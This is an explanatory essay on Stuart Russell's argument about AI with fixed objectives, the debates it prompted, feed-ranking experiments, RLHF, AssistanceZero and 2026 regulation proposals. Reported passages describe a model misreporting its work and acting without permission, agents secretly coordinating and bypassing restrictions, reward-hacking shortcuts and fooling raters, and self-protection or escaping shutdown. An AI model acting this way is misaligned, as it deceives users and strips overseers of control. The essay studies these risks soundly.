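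LeCun also argued that existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they pursued profit, planned for global warming decades ago and, in his view, outwitted everyone else. When Russell repeated this argument in 2020, Steven Pinker offered a simpler explanation: people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. In both explanations, the harm comes from a cost that the companies' objective leaves out, but Pinker's doesn't require a superhuman opponent.

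Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, tried to mediate. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio thought a solution was possible but not assured, and he liked Russell's idea of machines that act cautiously when they are uncertain. He also warned that someone might unleash a harmful system out of stupidity or greed for power, a danger that well-designed objectives would not remove. As machines and organisations grow more powerful, he argued, mistakes become more harmful and leave less time to react.

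### Would engineers be so careless?

Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, discussed the risks with Russell in June 2020. Unlike Mitchell, Pinker accepts that the ability to achieve a goal is separate from the goal itself, and he uses this to argue against the fear of machines taking over. He argues that intelligence and dominance go together in people because natural selection produced both. He also denies that every complex system must protect itself. An iPhone does nothing to stop its owner dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings because its goal is the survival of the colony.

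Neither example contradicts Russell. An iPhone doesn't plan, and the bee dies serving the goal that Pinker attributes to it. Russell claims only that a planning machine will protect itself when that helps it achieve its objective.

Pinker relies more on the good sense of engineers. They give cars brakes and catalytic converters as well as engines, and he thinks it would be "self-evidently moronic" to give an untested machine one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure. He also thinks a machine that pursued a single goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent. Russell answered that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as people would wish. He also called the number of goals a red herring, because any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and even a list of a thousand goals would leave out things people care about.

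Russell had little faith in testing either. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic circuits. To test a superhuman machine properly, engineers would have to simulate the whole world and all the ways the machine might use it.

Pinker argued that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee a machine's failures, it is also too complicated for a machine to outsmart people flawlessly. This is a good argument against stories of machines with near-magical foresight, which Russell also rejects. But the designers' task is harder, because they have to rule out every plan that would do serious harm, while the machine needs only one plan that works.

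Pinker also fears a waste of talent. He argued that if a tiny probability of extinction could justify any expense, people should prepare for the evolution of toxic killer gerbils, and they would have less brainpower for climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Russell replied that nobody is spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed killer gerbils.

Russell then described the danger more mildly than in the article, telling Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought people would probably get early warnings, and would either solve the problem or strongly restrict further development. But he insisted that they could not do so without discussing how the standard model might fail.

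### Reviews of the book

Leslie (2019), in *Raging robots, hapless humans*, criticized the book for the journal Nature. Scott Alexander (2020), a psychiatrist and blogger, welcomed the book that January in *Book Review*, praising Russell for making the danger sound normal and for claiming less than Bostrom. Russell's argument requires only that AI will eventually become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, not that machines will become superhuman overnight. Alexander thought critics had to strain to deny this, for example by claiming that intelligence has no meaning.

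Pinker came close to that a few months later, when he said there was no single power called intelligence on which to compare a squirrel, an octopus and a human. Russell had already answered a similar argument in his book. He wrote that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but that this is little comfort to them, since they survive only because people allow it.

Alexander was less happy with the book's examples of present-day harm. He cited studies suggesting that YouTube's algorithms do not tend to radicalise viewers and may do the opposite, though he noted that older versions may have been worse. He feared that weak claims about current AI would discredit the warnings about future AI. He granted that a careful reader would find Russell's qualifications in the book. The criticism applies more strongly to the article's unsupported claim about social media.

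In 2026 Alexander and Pinker were still arguing, though about AI catastrophe in general rather than Russell's book. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

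Pinker (2026) replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, beginning with a forecast, co-written by Alexander, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He noted that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In a satirical commentary, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) wrote that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it, and that they differ only about the nature of AI.

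## How the article's claims and proposals have fared since 2019

Alexander worried in 2020 that Russell's weak evidence on social media would discredit his warnings about future AI. Several large field experiments on social-media feeds have since supported part of what Russell wrote.

### Social media and democracy

Russell claimed that click-maximising algorithms manipulate people's preferences, with disastrous results for democracy. His own centre, CHAI, funded the competition that led to the newest experiment on such algorithms, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative feed rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed and applied one of five alternative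 rankings, or left the feed unchanged for a control group of 2,729.

One ranking moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third added news from credible outlets with different political leanings. The remaining two replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or were likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

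Across all five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds more a day on X, and they reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

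Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm X was using in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other party did not change.

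Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. They caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in unmeasured ways.

This asymmetry also matters for Russell's proposed remedy. A machine that learned people's preferences from the accounts they follow would count these new follows as evidence of what they want, even though an algorithm had helped to produce them. So Russell's 2022 worry about machines that shape the preferences they are supposed to satisfy already applies to a fairly simple system.

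Another experiment on X, run a year later, isolated the effect of hostile political posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign and altered their feeds for seven of those days. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Hostile political posts did not attract more engagement than moderate political ones, which counts against the idea that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks must favour hostility.

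During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and detected no change in the users' political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think the lasting effect of accounts users had already followed may explain this result too.

Russell was right that feeds can change what people think, but the measured effects are much too small to show a disaster. None of the experiments shows that an algorithm changes opinions to get more clicks. The change may be a side effect of showing people engaging posts, though by Russell's account of fixed objectives, a side effect on something the objective leaves out is enough to do harm. The experiments also altered individual feeds while the rest of the platform stayed the same. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because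 people would adapt their posts to it.

### Do language models escape the standard model?

Engineers write down a feed's objective directly. The language models behind today's chatbots acquire their behaviour in stages, and their objective is less obvious.

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing, then to imitate good answers written by people. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score highly. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests.

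Minimising prediction error was one of Russell's examples of the standard model. But a language model trained this way learns to write as people do, and in the process learns a great deal about what they want. It doesn't try to make text more predictable by changing the world. Training on human ratings comes closer to Russell's proposal, because the objective comes from people's choices rather than an engineer's list.

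The resemblance ends once developers have fitted the reward function, because training then treats it as complete. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, point out that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which rewards deception. They also argue that this training gives a model little reason to stay uncertain about what a user wants, because it rewards single answers and so discourages clarifying questions.

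Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and the model assigns one of them a 60% probability. Raters give a correct guess 1 and a wrong guess 0, so guessing earns 0.6 on average. They give a clarifying question only 0.3 because it doesn't accomplish anything yet, though it leads to a correct answer worth 1 on the next turn. A model trained on ratings of single responses will guess. If the rating depended only on the final result, minus 0.1 for the delay, asking would earn 0.9 and the model would ask.

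Automatically scored tasks are even closer to the standard model. If the score depends only on whether code passes the tests, a shortcut that passes them gets the same score as a proper solution. None of these stages makes a model accept correction for the reason Russell gave, that a person's refusal is evidence about what the person wants. Developers can reward a model for stopping when told to, or instruct it to stop, but the model is then following a rule.

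The stages complicate Russell's picture in one respect. Training selects only for behaviour that scores well, so the model may have picked up an aim that its designers never gave it but that happened to produce the same behaviour. The designers might then not know what the model is aiming for, a problem Midas didn't have because he knew what he had asked for.

### Ability without restraint

Mitchell expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries", and LeCun said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. LeCun's observation is out of date. Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) describes how businesses and individuals now use language models as agents that operate computers and act on their owners' behalf. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been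 advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

Language models have also acquired some of the social understanding that Mitchell thought machines lacked. Piccardi and colleagues used one in their experiment to identify posts that expressed attitudes such as distrust of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Its labels matched those of trained human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels matched one another. Mitchell can reply that such skills remain uneven and do not add up to general intelligence. But her timescale now looks too long for predicting when machines will be able to do consequential things without supervision.

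Her other claim was that the common sense a machine needs to be intelligent would also restrain it. The evidence from 2026 is not encouraging. In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Pearl, who draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model had become less lazy, but also less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

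In the terms of the off-switch game, this model acted at once when it should have asked. Pearl does not report a cause, but a model trained to persist might come to treat asking for permission as a way of giving up. Russell warned about this combination of more effort and less restraint, though the failure here was much milder than the one in his climate example. Pearl stresses that the model did not seem to have developed a tendency to "go rogue", and nothing in his account suggests that it resisted being switched off.

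Another event reported that month is closer to Russell's fear. According to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), OpenAI's agents had set up a secret network to coordinate with one another and had bypassed restrictions on them. LeCun had suggested in 2019 that people could build a second machine to neutralise a dangerous one, but that plan is less reassuring if the machines might cooperate. People did discover the network, however, which fits Russell's remark to Pinker that there would probably be early warnings.

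### An assistant that doesn't know the plan

Russell estimated in the article that it might take a decade to put the alternative to the standard model into practice. Six years later, Laidlaw and colleagues still called assistance games "poorly studied" as a way of training AI assistants. Earlier versions involved fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid, and many researchers dismissed the approach for anything complicated. It requires a machine to keep track of every goal the person might have and to have an accurate model of how people behave.

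Laidlaw and colleagues built a larger test in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each position holds one of ten types of block, counting air. Only the person can see the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

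If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability *p*, placing it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, considered on its own. The assistant should therefore place the block only if it is more than 50% sure. This makes learning difficult because an untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so when it was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, it soon learned to build almost nothing. Even with several adjustments, the PPO assistant built only 7% of the house.

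One of those adjustments, apparently harmless, rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting and then doing the work itself.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, is based on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero plans by simulating sequences of moves, which it can do only if it is given the rules and the conditions for winning. The assistant is not given the house the person wants or her next actions, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both. For every position in the grid, the network estimates the probability of each type of block. The assistant uses these predictions to plan, and revises them based on what the person builds.

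The simulated person that the assistant trained with also had to behave realistically. Programs that built houses as efficiently as possible were much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly. Programs that only imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best results by combining imitation with planning.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained roughly the way developers train language models. One learned to predict a builder's actions, and the other received further training to imitate an expert human helper. The assistants produced these results when working with the simulated person.

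| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. It learned from corrections as well. After it built some walls too high, a person broke one of the extra blocks and it removed the rest.

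This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while remaining unsure what someone wants, and that the calculations can be done on a much larger scale than before. It is weaker evidence about control, because the person in the game has an exact plan of the house, which people rarely have for their lives, and the assistant has nothing to gain from avoiding being switched off. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with training on human ratings, which is hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

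Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and a third model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge knows the task, fooling the user would not earn a reward. But the assistant would still be trained to satisfy the judge, so any mistakes in the judge's scoring would become mistakes in the assistant's objective. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Russell's book, not the newspaper article, for the larger hope that assistance games might help to control superintelligent AI.

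### From proof to certification

Russell took his case to wider audiences after 2019. The fourth edition of his textbook, which changed its account of objectives, appeared in 2020. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks, in 2021 and testified before Congress in July 2023. That September, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) reported his complaint that technology companies had held back regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens".

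Russell's language about governments has become harsher. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning in February that the race between companies could risk human extinction. Market Realist quoted him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies take that risk. Russell added that company heads may want to slow down but cannot do so alone.

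In September Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down together. He compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes every driver reduce speed without stopping the race. According to InternetUA's summary, the plan would put independent safety assessors inside AI companies and set common standards for leading companies in democratic countries, possibly backed by regulation. Authoritarian states would be invited into a wider agreement later.

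Russell rejected the comparison, arguing that a new airliner may enter service only when it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Slowing down would give researchers more time, but if that time ran out before they finished their work, a company could still release a model. He also noticed that Amodei's own essay calls for models to have safety certificates once they reach certain levels of ability, which is close to what he wants.

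The GPT-6.1 cancellation illustrates the difference between voluntary restraint and a legal requirement. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Without a legal requirement, a company can still release a model after poor test results. Russell's scheme would require the developer to show that the model was safe before anyone could use it. InternetUA reported that President Trump opposed tighter regulation and called fears of catastrophe fake.

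Russell also suggested, as a standard for certification, that the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system should be about one in 100 million a year. He contrasted this with the one in ten or one in five that he says some company heads estimate. Testing alone could not establish that the risk was so low, because observers would need about 300 million years of combined operation without a failure to be 95% confident of it. Regulators would instead have to rely on an argument about how the system works, which is presumably why the 2019 article asked for provable safety. Such a proof would hold only if its assumptions were true, and the off-switch theorem shows how much can depend on them.

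The next month Russell seemed to give up on alignment. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quoted his reaction to OpenAI's decision: "I think it's about time." A fuller account, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports that he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. He thinks it has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

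This is consistent with the 2019 article, in which Russell based safety on the machine's awareness that it might be wrong rather than on perfect knowledge of people's preferences. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. If they can't fully align a system in advance, an outside check before release and the ability to intervene afterwards become more important.

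In a November interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, summarised in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell still recommended machines that remain uncertain about their goals. But he also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, using a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. A machine that always deferred to people would not need such a code, so it would be for machines that others had built differently, including freely available models whose users can remove the safeguards. For those models, he suggested a security lock built into the chips.
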